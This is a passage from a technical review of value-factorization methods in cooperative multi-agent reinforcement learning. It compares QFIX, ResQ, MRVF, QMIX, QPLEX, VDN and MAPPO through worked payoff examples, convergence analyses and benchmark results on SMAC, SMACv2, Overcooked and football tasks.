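Baisero and colleagues compared Q+FIX with VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on SMACv2, the revised StarCraft benchmark, which draws unit types at random. The nine scenarios combined three races with teams of 5, 10 and 20 units, and each method had five runs of ten million steps per scenario. The correcting layer raised the returns of VDN and QMIX to about QPLEX's level. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios and fell behind in three. In the remaining two, its returns were unstable and dropped during training, unlike Q+FIX's.

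Averaged over the scenarios, all three Q+FIX variants finished slightly ahead of QPLEX, even when the best and worst quarters of the runs are ignored. Baisero and colleagues also estimated how likely a random run of one method is to beat a random run of another throughout training. Only Q+FIX-sum was better than every other method by a statistically significant margin.

The ranking of the older methods depends on the measure. QPLEX had the highest final return, followed by QMIX and then VDN, but it had the lowest win rate, while QMIX and VDN won about equally often. The rewards in SMACv2 evidently don't track winning very closely. Q+FIX did well on both measures, so its result is more robust than any claim about QPLEX and QMIX from these runs.

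The sum and linear variants also have the smallest mixing networks. For battles with Protoss units, the numbers of parameters, leaving out the agents' own networks, were:

| Method | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |

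VDN has no mixing parameters. Q+FIX-mono is larger than QMIX, so Baisero and colleagues checked whether its better results came from its size. On the six scenarios with 5 or 10 agents, a smaller Q+FIX-mono did as well as the full one, and making the QMIX network about four times larger did not improve its results.

As with QPLEX, the QFIX versions tested on SMACv2 compute their weights from the state alone and are therefore incomplete. This isn't a problem in the second benchmark, the cooking game Overcooked, because all agents see the whole kitchen. Baisero and colleagues used five kitchen layouts, with 20 runs per method. For stability, they penalized large corrections during the first tenth of training and gradually removed the penalty.

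In each Overcooked layout, at least one Q+FIX variant matched or beat every baseline, with the largest gains in the two hardest layouts. Q+FIX-mono did best in those two, even though plain QMIX had trouble in several layouts and sometimes did worse than VDN. Dividing labour efficiently helps in these kitchens, but agents don't strictly need to match their actions at the same moment, which may be why VDN did well. Baisero and colleagues did not run QPLEX on Overcooked, so the two complete methods can be compared only on SMACv2.

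### Adding a residual instead of a weight

Other methods correct a simple joint value by adding a second function. In *ResQ*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2022) write the joint value as a main function, which is monotonic in the utilities, plus a residual that is never positive. A mask sets the residual to zero at the greedy joint action. The main function is highest at that joint action, and the residual can only lower the values of other joint actions, so IGM holds.

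In the three-action game, for example, a main function that sums utilities of 4 for A and 0 for B and C gives 8 for two As, 4 for one and 0 for none. Adding a residual of −16 to the cells with one A reproduces the payoff table. This resembles QTRAN's inequality, except that the residual makes up the gap exactly.

However, Tao and colleagues prove that ResQ can lose the best joint action after finding it. In the game, for example, while the mask is at (A, A), a main value of 20 and a residual of −20 for (B, B) fit its payoff of 0 perfectly. If the main function drifts to that value, (B, B) becomes the greedy joint action even though the error never rose.

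In *Residual Q-Networks for Value Function Factorizing in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pina, De Silva and colleagues (2022) instead add a separate correction to each agent's utility and sum the results. They prove that IGM holds for the sum if the corrections don't depend on the current joint action. But their network computes the corrections from the mean and maximum of the utilities of the actions chosen during the episode. In a one-step game, both equal the utility of the chosen action, so the corrections can depend on the current joint action.

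The network can therefore produce almost any table, and it reproduced the three-action payoffs to within 0.01. For the same reason, the structure doesn't guarantee IGM, so the agents may not both prefer A even if the table is accurate. In tests with three runs per method, residual Q-networks learned more steadily than the alternatives on most small grid tasks but had no clear advantage on StarCraft.

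### Outside the condition, and inside it with the wrong ranking

A complete factorization can represent only values that satisfy IGM. On tasks whose values don't satisfy it, a closer fit can make the learning target worse. In the private coin game with equal data on all four cases, VDN's sum gives the correct expectation of 0.5 throughout.

By direct calculation, QPLEX and QFIX fit the four payoffs with half of VDN's squared error, but the maximum of $Q_{tot}$ then averages 0.75, which is too high. A monotonic mixing function overestimates by the same amount in the hidden coin game when it receives the state. VDN, which is less expressive, avoids this overestimate.

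When a task satisfies IGM, a complete factorization can represent the correct values, but only with utilities that already rank the right actions first. Suppose both agents in the three-action game currently prefer B. $Q_{tot}$ for two As then can't exceed $Q_{tot}$ for two Bs, even though two As pay 8 and two Bs pay 0. If each joint action appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives both of these joint actions a value of about 4 and matches the other seven payoffs exactly.

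For $Q_{tot}$ to reach 4 when both agents choose A, the weight on their advantages has to fall almost to zero. An ordinary gradient would then hardly change the agents' utilities for A, even though $Q_{tot}$ is 4 too low there. If training treats the advantages in the correction as constants, the error raises those utilities without being scaled down by the small weight. This fits Baisero and colleagues' explanation of why doing so helps. Tao and colleagues find, however, that QPLEX can still settle on a suboptimal joint action if that action is already greedy.

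## Whether training finds the best joint action

A complete factorization can represent the correct values of any task that satisfies IGM, but training may not find them. Training fits $Q_{tot}$ to targets that contain its own earlier estimates, using data that the agents collect themselves. The estimates may grow without limit or settle at values that make the wrong joint action greedy. Convergence theorems exist for idealised training, in which every fit is exact. Two recent papers analyse training when the agents' current choices shape the data, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions.

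### When additive estimates diverge

Wang and colleagues analyse training in rounds. Each round computes the target for every joint action, then replaces $Q_{tot}$ with the allowed function that has the smallest squared error, weighted by how common each joint action is in the data. They assume that each agent's observation reveals the full state, as they do in their formula for VDN's utilities. Such theorems need a restriction like this because no algorithm can compute an optimal policy for every Dec-POMDP with no time limit.

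Q-learning on joint actions converges because its update is a contraction. If two sets of estimates differ by at most 1, they differ by at most $\gamma$ after the update. Wang and colleagues prove that additive factorization loses this property. They also construct a task with two agents and two states. If all joint actions are equally common in the data and $\gamma$ is above 0.8, the additive estimates for this task grow to infinity from any starting point.

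A simple invented task has the same threshold. Two agents look after a machine. If both work, the team earns 1. If only one works, the team earns nothing but the machine keeps running. If both leave, it stops for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a running machine is worth 10. Let $V$ be the current estimate of that value:

| | B works | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A works** | $1 + 0.9V$ | $0.9V$ |
| **A leaves** | $0.9V$ | 0 |

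With equal data on all four cells, the best-fitting sum's estimate for the top left cell is three quarters of that cell's target, plus a quarter of each neighbour's target, minus a quarter of the opposite cell's target. The new estimate is therefore $0.75 + 1.125V$. If the estimate starts at zero, it passes the correct value of 10 in the ninth round and reaches about 2,160 after 50 rounds.

The cause is the same as in the buzzer game. One agent is enough to keep the machine running, but a sum also adds credit for the second, so it overestimates the value when both work. Each round then uses the overestimate to compute the next target. QMIX's standard mixing network makes the same error in the buzzer game, which probably explains why its estimates also diverged in the two-state test of QPLEX described earlier.

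This error cannot arise if every target is itself a sum. Suppose all agents see the state, and both the reward and the transition probabilities are sums with one term per agent:

$$R(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i r_i(s, a_i), \qquad T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_i F_i(s' \mid s, a_i)$$

The target is then

$$\sum_i \Big[ r_i(s, a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} F_i(s' \mid s, a_i)\, V(s') \Big]$$

whatever the current estimates $V$ are. In such a decomposable task, the additive fit is exact in every round, so it converges as ordinary Q-learning does if the data cover every joint action. An example is a team in which chance picks one agent at each step and only that agent's action takes effect. The machine task is not decomposable, because no sum equals 1 when both agents leave and 0 otherwise.

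Decomposability is sufficient but not necessary for a sum of the agents' values to be exact. For example, the sum can be exact for two robots working in separate halls, even though the probabilities of their moves multiply instead of adding up.

### What near-greedy data guarantee

Whether the estimates diverge also depends on the data. If each agent in the machine task leaves with probability $q$, independently of the other, the update becomes

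$$V \leftarrow (1 - q^2) + \gamma\,(1 + q^2)\,V$$

Under epsilon-greedy exploration with $\epsilon = 0.1$, an agent that prefers to work still leaves with probability $q = 0.05$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate then settles at about 10.2, close to the correct 10, and it would diverge only if $q$ were above a third. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that threshold falls to about 0.1.

Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the agents keep collecting new data with their current policy and $\epsilon$ is small enough, additive training has at least one fixed point at which the greedy joint actions are optimal. In their two-state task, the estimates were stable at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.01 but diverged with purely random play.

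The proof identifies a bounded region of value functions that all lead to the optimal policy, and shows that updating any of them gives another value function in the region. A standard theorem then guarantees a fixed point inside it. Wang and colleagues call this local convergence, but the argument they outline shows only that the estimates stay in the region. The estimates could keep changing without settling, although this would not change what the agents do.

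The theorem also doesn't cover how training reaches the region. In the three-action game with a prize of 8, agents that already prefer B can stay at a payoff of 0 when trained on near-greedy data.

### What a complete factorization guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that training with the full class of values that satisfy IGM converges to the correct values from any starting point. The data must include every joint action with positive probability, but the agents need not have chosen their actions independently. Because the class can represent every target exactly, each round has zero error and gives the same result as a round of ordinary Q-learning.

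Ties require a small correction. Wang and colleagues read IGM as an equality, and under that reading the error in the XOR game that Fu and colleagues analysed can approach zero but never reach it. This hardly matters in practice, because a close enough fit still makes an optimal joint action greedy.

A more important limitation is that the theorem assumes the best fit has been found and doesn't show how to find it. If QPLEX's agents both prefer B in the three-action game, the best fit with that ranking has a large error. The idealised algorithm would replace it with the exact fit that ranks A first, but gradient descent has to reach that fit in small steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out exploration and gradient-based optimisation.

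They also tested the methods offline on nine SMAC maps, adding the full state to every agent's observation to match the theory. The data were recordings of every battle a VDN team fought while learning. QPLEX and QTRAN did best, while a new VDN team trained on the same recordings performed poorly. This agrees with the theory, although QTRAN only approximates the IGM condition.

### Stable points

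Tao and colleagues study how training can settle on the wrong joint action. They point out that parts of the training loss depend on which joint action is greedy, but gradient descent treats those parts as fixed. For example, epsilon-greedy exploration makes the greedy joint action the most common one in the data. Weighted QMIX's weights, ResQ's mask and QPLEX's state values also depend on which joint action is greedy. When the greedy joint action changes, the loss changes abruptly.

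They therefore describe training as a series of jumps from one greedy joint action to the next. To test whether a joint action is stable, they assume it is greedy, fix the parts of the loss that depend on which action is greedy, and minimise the loss. The joint action is stable if the resulting utilities make it greedy again. It is strongly stable if this holds for every solution that minimises the loss, and weakly stable if it holds for only some of them.

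The hunt with a penalty of 2 shows why near-greedy training can stay at a wrong action. Suppose two predators are next to a prey and each has six actions, one of which is to capture. The team earns 10 if both capture, loses 2 if one does, and otherwise gets nothing. By direct calculation, the smallest average squared errors of a monotonic fit are:

| How the agents act | Capture ranked last | Capture ranked first |
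|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.64 | 0.79 |
| Avoiding capture, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.010 | 0.065 |

With random play, the best fit makes capture the greedy action. Once the agents avoid capture, each captures only when it explores, with a probability of 1 in 120, so both capture together in 1 of 14,400 cases. A fit that ranks capture last gets the value of joint capture wrong by 12, but this error has little weight because joint capture is so rare. Ranking capture first would cause errors in much more common cases, so avoiding capture is stable. Tao and colleagues show that capturing together is also stable, so the outcome depends on which of the two policies the agents are following when exploration fades.

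Their experiments support this explanation. QMIX learned to hunt at a penalty of 2 when exploration fell over a million steps instead of 50,000, and also when the agents acted at random throughout training. Both schedules failed at a penalty of 5. By the same calculation, random play still favours capture at that penalty, but by a smaller margin (4.96 against 5.68), so the exact fit for two predators doesn't explain the failure.

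A more expressive form can also have wrong stable points. In the QPLEX example above, the errors for two As and two Bs pull the state value in opposite directions and cancel. The weight on the advantages for two As is zero, so the error there doesn't reach the utilities for A. Tao and colleagues give a table in which QMIX easily finds the optimum but QPLEX has two suboptimal stable points.

According to one analysis, training is certain to find the best joint action only if that action is strongly stable and no other joint action is stable. Weighted QMIX, QPLEX and ResQ do not meet this condition.

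### Improving the choice in rounds

Tao and colleagues consider this condition nearly impossible to meet with a single fit. Their method, multi-round value factorization (MRVF), instead has the agents choose several times before they act. It trains an unrestricted joint value $Q_{jt}$ by temporal-difference learning and proceeds as follows:

1. In the first round, a monotonic $Q_{tot}$ learns to match $Q_{jt}$, and the agents select its greedy joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^1$.
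2. In each later round $k$, every agent's network also receives the previous joint action $\bar{\mathbf{a}}^{k-1}$. The target for each joint action is now its improvement over that choice, with negative numbers replaced by zero:
$$\max\big\{Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - Q_{jt}(\mathbf{h}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}^{k-1}),\ 0\big\}$$
3. If the new greedy joint action has a higher $Q_{jt}$ than the previous one, the agents continue to the next round. Otherwise they stop and carry out the previous one.

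Suppose the three-action game has a reward of 8 for two As, but now 3 for two Bs and 5 for two Cs. With equal data, the best monotonic fit selects two Cs. In the second round, two As have a target of 3 and every other joint action has a target of 0, including those with a reward of −12. Because the targets no longer include the penalties, the agents switch to A. A third round finds no improvement, so they stay with A.

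The method relies on a theorem about monotonic fits. If the targets are not all equal and exploration is rare enough, a joint action with the lowest target cannot be a stable point. If it were greedy, no joint action with a higher target could have a higher fitted value. Raising one of those values to its target would then reduce the error without violating monotonicity. Every joint action that is no better than the previous choice has the lowest target, so each round must improve on the last until the team reaches the optimum.

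The proof assumes an exact monotonic fit and a particular kind of exploration, in which the whole team draws a random joint action with probability $\epsilon$ instead of each agent exploring separately. Two agents then deviate together no less often than one deviates alone, which removes the imbalance seen in the hunt. During training, the team also carries out the choice from a randomly selected round 20% of the time, so that $Q_{jt}$ learns accurate values for these choices.

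MRVF gives up separate execution, because in every round the agents need to know their teammates' previous choices, and deciding when to stop requires $Q_{jt}$, which takes all their histories as input. Tao and colleagues note that the method can be viewed as several rounds of communication.

MRVF was tested with three rounds on randomly generated games. In games with three agents and five actions each, only 5 of the 125 joint actions have a positive payoff, and MRVF always found the best one. QMIX ended up near the smallest positive payoff, and QTRAN and Weighted QMIX ended up between QMIX and MRVF. In games with five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions have a positive payoff. MRVF no longer found the best one reliably there, but it still did better than the other methods.

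In the hunt with eight predators, MRVF did best at penalties of 2 and 5, and at 5 the other methods mostly avoided capturing prey. But the comparison leaves out POW, which also solved a hunt with a penalty of 5 in its developers' tests. The second round supplied 30% of MRVF's final choices when there was no penalty and nearly 50% at the highest penalty. The third round supplied only about 5%.

On SMAC, MRVF was best or within five percentage points of the best in six scenarios, compared with four for NA²Q, three each for QMIX and ResQ, and one each for QPLEX, QTRAN and Weighted QMIX. MRVF with a single round did almost as well. Tao and colleagues attribute the small gain from extra rounds to the information agents get about their teammates' intentions, which the other methods lack. The comparison also put Weighted QMIX at a disadvantage by using $\alpha = 0.1$ throughout, whereas its developers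 had chosen 0.5 or 0.75 for SMAC.

### Mixing without a constraint

*Beyond Monotonicity* proposes a simpler solution: remove QMIX's monotonicity constraint and let the mixing weights take either sign. The network then no longer guarantees IGM, but the paper argues that near-greedy exploration leads training to solutions that satisfy it anyway.

The analysis covers a single decision with known payoffs $y(\mathbf{a})$ and one best joint action. It treats the utilities as a vector $\mathbf{q}$ that moves continuously downhill on the loss:

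$$\dot{\mathbf{q}} = -\nabla_{\mathbf{q}} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{q}), \qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{q}) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \mu(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{q})\,\big(y(\mathbf{a}) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}; \mathbf{q})\big)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of each joint action. Each agent chooses actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q_i/\tau}$, so it acts almost greedily when the temperature $\tau$ is low. This is a smooth substitute for epsilon-greedy exploration.

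An unconstrained mixing function can reproduce every payoff even when the agents' utilities are highest for the wrong actions. With uniformly random data, nothing favours one exact fit over another. *Beyond Monotonicity* claims that near-greedy data favour exact fits that satisfy IGM. Its central theorem states that these fits are stable, while exact fits that violate IGM are saddle points, from which training escapes. The theorem assumes that each agent has a unique best action, that the mixing function's output changes with the utilities near the exact fits, and that $\tau$ is low.

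### Testing the stability argument

The claim about saddle points cannot be correct. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it is never negative. An exact fit has zero loss, so it is a global minimum whichever joint action it makes greedy. It cannot be a saddle point, because the loss would then have to fall below zero in some direction.

A small counterexample confirms this. Suppose two agents earn 8 if both play A, −12 if only one does and 0 if both play B. Let each agent's utility be 0 for A and 1 for B, and let

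$$Q_{tot} = 8 - 20\,(Q_1 + Q_2) + 32\,Q_1 Q_2$$

This reproduces all four payoffs, but the agents choose B and earn 0. The example meets the theorem's assumptions. After a small change in the utilities, gradient descent returns to an exact fit in which both agents still prefer B. The loss measures only the accuracy of the values, so it does not favour a higher payoff.

The proof also assumes that at least one agent can raise the payoff by switching to its part of the best joint action. In the counterexample, such a switch lowers the payoff from 0 to −12. The proof therefore does not cover the coordination problems that monotonic mixing cannot handle.

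The model's gradient also includes the effect of the utilities on the data distribution $\mu$. Training with a replay buffer ignores this effect because it treats the sampled data as given. Even if training included it, the effect would lead the agents away from joint actions with large errors, not towards those with high payoffs.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. The unconstrained version of QMIX, trained with epsilon-greedy exploration, learned every payoff and chose the best joint action in two three-by-three games. One was the three-action game with a prize of 12. The other paid 12 when both agents played A and 10 when at least one played C. QMIX itself earned 0 in the first game and 10 in the second. QPLEX and QTRAN also chose the best joint action in both games, though QPLEX's estimates for the other joint actions were far off. These games therefore show no advantage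 for the unconstrained version over complete factorizations. According to the paper, the unconstrained version fails when the agents always act at random, so exploration seems to matter, though the theorem doesn't explain why.

### The target before the condition holds

In longer tasks, removing the constraint also causes a problem with the learning target. Until IGM holds, the greedy joint action may not maximise $Q_{tot}$, so the usual target can be too low. *Beyond Monotonicity* therefore borrows the target of SARSA, a learning rule that uses the next action the agents took instead of the best one:

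$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', s', \mathbf{a}')$$

It then averages such targets over different numbers of steps.

This target needs no maximum, but it estimates the value of what the team did, including its exploratory mistakes. In the three-action game with a prize of 8, agents that prefer A and explore with $\epsilon = 0.05$ get about 6.7 on average. If an earlier step offered a safe alternative worth 7, the team would learn to take it and miss the 8. The replay buffer also adds actions from older policies, and the method does not correct for them.

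Removing the constraint was not enough on StarCraft, where the unconstrained version did very poorly on the 3s5z_vs_3s6z map with the ordinary target and epsilon-greedy exploration. This is evidence against the idea that near-greedy training corrects itself. In preliminary tests, more exploration consistently improved the unconstrained version but did not help ordinary QMIX.

The full method adds the SARSA target and a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It outperformed QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three hard SMAC maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. On 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, it learned more slowly than QMIX and reached about the same final performance. Adding the target or the bonus to ordinary QMIX did not consistently improve it, so the gains seem to depend on the combination.

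### Comparing the two accounts

Both papers argue that a more expressive mixing function is not enough to find the best joint action, and both base their explanations on how the current greedy choice shapes the data. Tao and colleagues argue that near-greedy data can trap a team at a poor joint action, whereas *Beyond Monotonicity* claims that such data help the team escape.

The theorem in *Beyond Monotonicity* would not contradict the hunt example even if it were true, because the two cover different cases. In the hunt example, a monotonic fit must leave some errors, and near-greedy data determine which errors matter. The theorem concerns exact fits, which leave no errors for the data to weight.

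With unconstrained mixing, every joint action, including the best one, is weakly stable under the stable-point test. Whichever joint action is greedy, a flexible enough mixing function can fit the payoffs exactly while keeping it greedy, but can fit them equally well with a different greedy action. The loss alone therefore doesn't determine where training ends, which must also depend on the starting values, the order of the data and the optimiser. This is consistent with the successes on small games, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find the best joint action.

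The theorem about additive training is consistent with these results. With near-greedy data, VDN can stay at the optimal policy once it is there, and QMIX can stay at a poor policy in the hunt. A team therefore needs enough early exploration to find the best joint action before its data narrow to near-greedy actions. Both recent analyses assume fixed payoffs at a single decision, so they don't cover the case S2Q was designed for, in which the best joint action changes during training.

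## How the methods compare on benchmarks

Developers of new methods ran most of the experiments described so far, and they have more reason to tune their own method than the others. Published rankings also conflict. For example, QPLEX outperformed QMIX in its developers' tests but did worse than QMIX in another paper. Readers can more easily judge whether a richer factorization helps when one team tunes all the methods in the same way.

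### What tuning did for QMIX

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hu, Harding and colleagues read the code of several successors to QMIX. They found that the reported gains depended heavily on implementation settings unrelated to the mixing function, so they tested those settings on plain QMIX.

Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had the largest effect. QMIX and most of its successors used RMSProp. When several copies of the game ran in parallel to supply experience, switching to Adam raised QMIX's win rate on the SMAC map corridor by 100 percentage points.

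Exploration and network width also affected performance. Decreasing $\epsilon$ over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 added 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but decreasing it over a million steps made training collapse. Widening the layers from 64 to 256 units added 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and widening the agents' recurrent layers helped more than widening the mixing network.

Other settings affected speed and stability:

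- Targets that average over different numbers of steps sped up learning, provided that the longer ones got little weight.
- A replay buffer of 5,000 episodes gave steadier learning than one of 20,000. Hu and colleagues explain that experience goes out of date faster when several agents are learning.
- For a fixed amount of experience, fewer parallel games gave better results, because training then made more updates. But the runs took longer and were less stable.

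Hu and colleagues then tuned QMIX separately for each map. Its best median win rate rose from 0% to 100% on corridor, from 0% to 93% on 6h_vs_8z and from 3% to 93% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. These are the three maps where no method won more than 3% of battles in the journal paper on QMIX. The mixing function stayed monotonic, so that restriction cannot have caused the earlier failures. The new win rates show what QMIX can reach when tuned for each map, and a user with a new task should expect lower ones.

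The settings also interact, so a change that helps in one setup may do nothing in another. *Beyond Monotonicity* reports no benefit from lengthening exploration from 50,000 to 500,000 steps in tests that included the map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Hu and colleagues had gained 23 points on that map from a similar change.

### The same search for every method

Hu and colleagues next retested QMIX's relatives. For each method, they tried the optional settings on and off and ran the same kind of grid search over the numerical ones. All methods gathered experience from eight parallel games, and each had five runs per task. The table gives median win rates in percent for nine of the harder SMAC maps, and returns for a hunt in which two predators must catch the prey together:

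| Task | VDN | QMIX | Qatten | QPLEX | Weighted QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2c_vs_64zg | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 43 | 75 | 62 | 68 | 56 |
| corridor | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 96 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 87 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 75 |
| MMM2 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
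| 27m_vs_30m | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hunt (return) | 39 | 40 | – | 39 | 39 |
| **Average** | 91.2 | 94.9 | 92.7 | 92.5 | 90.5 |

The average counts a return of 40 in the hunt as 100%, and Qatten's average covers only the maps.

Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its successors under comparable settings, but the evidence for that ranking is thin. All five methods reached at least 95% on six of the nine maps and at least 90% on a seventh, so only 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z separate them clearly. QMIX leads QPLEX by seven points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and by six on 6h_vs_8z, which are small margins with five runs per method. Widening the network changed QMIX's score on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by more than twice its lead there.

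The table is better evidence against the opposite claim, that a richer factorization performs better on SMAC. The QPLEX paper reported an average lead of at least ten points, but the table shows no such lead. Even VDN scores close to the others. Nearly all of its deficit against QMIX comes from 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and it has the highest score on 6h_vs_8z.

### Doubts about SMAC

Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a better method to score higher. A more basic objection, from the 2022 paper that introduced SMACv2, is that agents can solve some SMAC maps with almost no observation. The original battles vary so little that a team can do well by repeating a learned sequence of moves, without reacting to what it sees. Hong and colleagues also found that QMIX still won almost half its battles when they cut the units' sight range to zero. A benchmark with this weakness is a poor test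 of how well agents coordinate using private observations.

A memorized sequence is much less useful on SMACv2, which randomizes unit types. Baisero and colleagues ran VDN, QMIX and QPLEX on it as baselines for QFIX, using PyMARL2's existing settings for all three. Their comparison is more neutral than most because they had no stake in how these three methods ranked against each other.

The comparison still produced no clear winner, because QPLEX had the highest final return but the lowest win rate. Baisero and colleagues prioritize the return, since the methods learn to maximize it, but someone who wants a team that wins battles would prioritize the win rate. The two measures can also move in opposite directions within a single training run. With ten Terran units, QPLEX's return dropped sharply at around nine million steps, while its win rate recovered for a time.

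The learning curves show that in as many as six of the nine scenarios, QMIX learned quickly at first but then settled at a lower return than the best methods. A comparison could therefore favour QMIX if training stopped early, but a method with a richer form of decomposition if it continued.

Comparisons between these methods are less certain when training is slow, because researchers can make fewer runs. One SMACv2 run took Baisero and colleagues 5 to 20 hours, mostly because the game itself is slow, and they made five runs per method and scenario. For Overcooked they used JaxMARL, a library with much faster simulations. A run of five million steps took 15 to 60 minutes, so they could make 20 runs per method.

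*An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) argues that the field relies too heavily on SMAC and Google Research Football, two team games that don't adequately test the abilities that warehouse robots or search-and-rescue teams need. The paper evaluates well-known methods on other fully cooperative tasks, some with image observations, and concludes that many methods considered state of the art on the two games may do worse than standard baselines elsewhere. A high rank on SMAC is therefore weak grounds for choosing a method for a different task. Other researchers can repeat the comparison with the accompanying code, PyMARLzoo+, which covers Overcooked and tasks such as jointly pushing boxes.

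### Policy gradients and the question of budget

MAPPO, the best-known policy-gradient method for teams, trains a policy for each agent together with a central network that estimates the value of the current state. This network doesn't score joint actions, so MAPPO needs neither a mixing function nor IGM. MAPPO also limits how far each update can change the policy, so it can use a batch of experience for several updates before discarding it.

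Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, set up a broad comparison of the two approaches. They tested nine methods, including independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX, COMA and MAPPO, on 25 tasks:

- six small payoff games, including five versions of Claus and Boutilier's penalty game with penalties from 0 to 100;
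- four navigation and communication tasks;
- five SMAC maps;
- seven foraging tasks, in which agents have levels and can pick up an item only if their levels add up to at least the item's level;
- three warehouse tasks, in which robots earn a reward only for a completed delivery.

Papoudakis and colleagues tuned every method on one task from each group, running each combination of settings three times, and then used the best settings for the whole group. This is closer to ordinary use than tuning on each map, because the settings were not tuned on most of the tasks. The final scores come from five runs.

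The training budgets are the contentious part of the design. VDN and QMIX reuse old experience from the replay buffer, while MAPPO and similar methods need fresh experience from the current policy. Papoudakis and colleagues therefore gave MAPPO and similar methods ten times as many steps: 20 million against 2 million in the foraging and navigation tasks, and 40 million against 4 million in SMAC and the warehouse. They consider this fair because methods that don't reuse experience are not generally slower when the simulator is fast. That is reasonable for researchers who train in simulation and pay for computing time. It would be the wrong comparison for robots that must gather experience in a real warehouse, where each step takes the same time and resources whichever method uses it.

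Fu and colleagues cite this study among several in which policy-gradient methods like MAPPO did surprisingly well against value decomposition. Their own experiments compare versions of MAPPO with RODE, a value decomposition method that also learns roles for the agents. On ten SMAC maps, with six runs each, MAPPO with a shared network and role labels had a higher median win rate than RODE on seven, tied at 100% on two and had a lower one on 3s5z_vs_3s6z (84% against 97%). Three of the seven leads were about three points or less. The largest were on corridor (100% against 66%), 3s_vs_5z (100% against 79%) and 5m_vs_6m (89% against 71%).

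This shows that MAPPO can beat one strong value decomposition method, but the table doesn't include a well-tuned QMIX, which also came close to 100% on most hard maps in tests by Hu and colleagues. They found four other policy-based methods weaker than all five value decomposition methods. The best of the four, their own RIIT, averaged 84.0%, and the other three averaged between 29% and 67%. Neither result settles how the two families compare, because each depends on which methods were tested.

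Small design choices again had large effects. On 5m_vs_6m, MAPPO's win rate fell from 89% to 35% when Fu and colleagues removed the role labels, and was 44% when they gave every agent a separate network. On MMM2, the labels made little difference, but separate networks cut the win rate from 91% to 13%. No two factorizations in Hu and colleagues' table differ by as much on any map.

In Google Research Football, Fu and colleagues compared MAPPO with CDS, which adds exploration rewards to a value decomposition method. MAPPO did better in five of six scenarios, and in the harder counterattack scenario it won 68% of the time, compared with 35% for CDS. MAPPO did clearly worse than CDS in a simple two-player passing task. They suspect that misleading rewards for moving closer to the goal kept MAPPO from learning a better policy there.

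The football results also compare factorizations, because Fu and colleagues ran CDS on top of both QMIX and QPLEX. The QPLEX version did better in four scenarios, with the largest gap on corner kicks (21% against 2%), and slightly worse in both counterattack scenarios. This is some of the better evidence that a richer factorization can help outside small payoff tables, though six runs of one combined method don't show how general the benefit is.

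### Tasks with several equally good conventions

Fu and colleagues designed a game called Bridge to extend their argument about the XOR game to tasks with many steps. Two agents start at opposite ends of a bridge that only one can cross at a time, and each has to reach the other's starting point. One agent must step aside for the other, and it doesn't matter which. At every step, the team loses reward in proportion to how far the agents are from their goals.

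The best possible score is −0.48. These are the averages over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| QMIX | −1.18 (0.70) |
| QPLEX | −1.48 (1.30) |
| Policy gradient, one shared policy | −0.64 (0.02) |
| Policy gradient, shared network with role labels | −0.48 (0.00) |
| Policy gradient, separate networks | −0.48 (0.00) |

The policy-gradient agents succeeded every time, as long as something distinguished them from each other. QMIX and QPLEX did worse than even a single policy shared by both agents.

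The failure probably comes from training, not from the IGM condition, because utilities can easily represent a plan in which agent 1 goes first and agent 2 waits. The VDN paper used a very similar game, Switch, in which shared weights worked better with role labels than without them. The large spread between the QMIX and QPLEX runs also suggests that the outcome depended on chance during training. Three runs on one small map show that these methods can fail at such a task, but not how often they would fail with other settings.

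Learning all the conventions at once is harder. In Fu and colleagues' permutation game, each of four agents picks one of four actions, and the team earns a reward only if all the choices differ. Of the 256 joint actions, 24 succeed. Agents that choose independently can settle on only one of the 24, because if they mixed several, two agents would sometimes pick the same action.

Fu and colleagues therefore let the agents choose in sequence, each knowing the earlier choices, and this policy learned to produce all 24. On a StarCraft map with two marines and one enemy, such agents learned to take turns shooting. The enemy turned towards whichever marine had just fired, so it kept switching between them and reached neither. However, these agents must share their actions at every step, and they learn more slowly, especially in large teams.

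### Why a limited form can win

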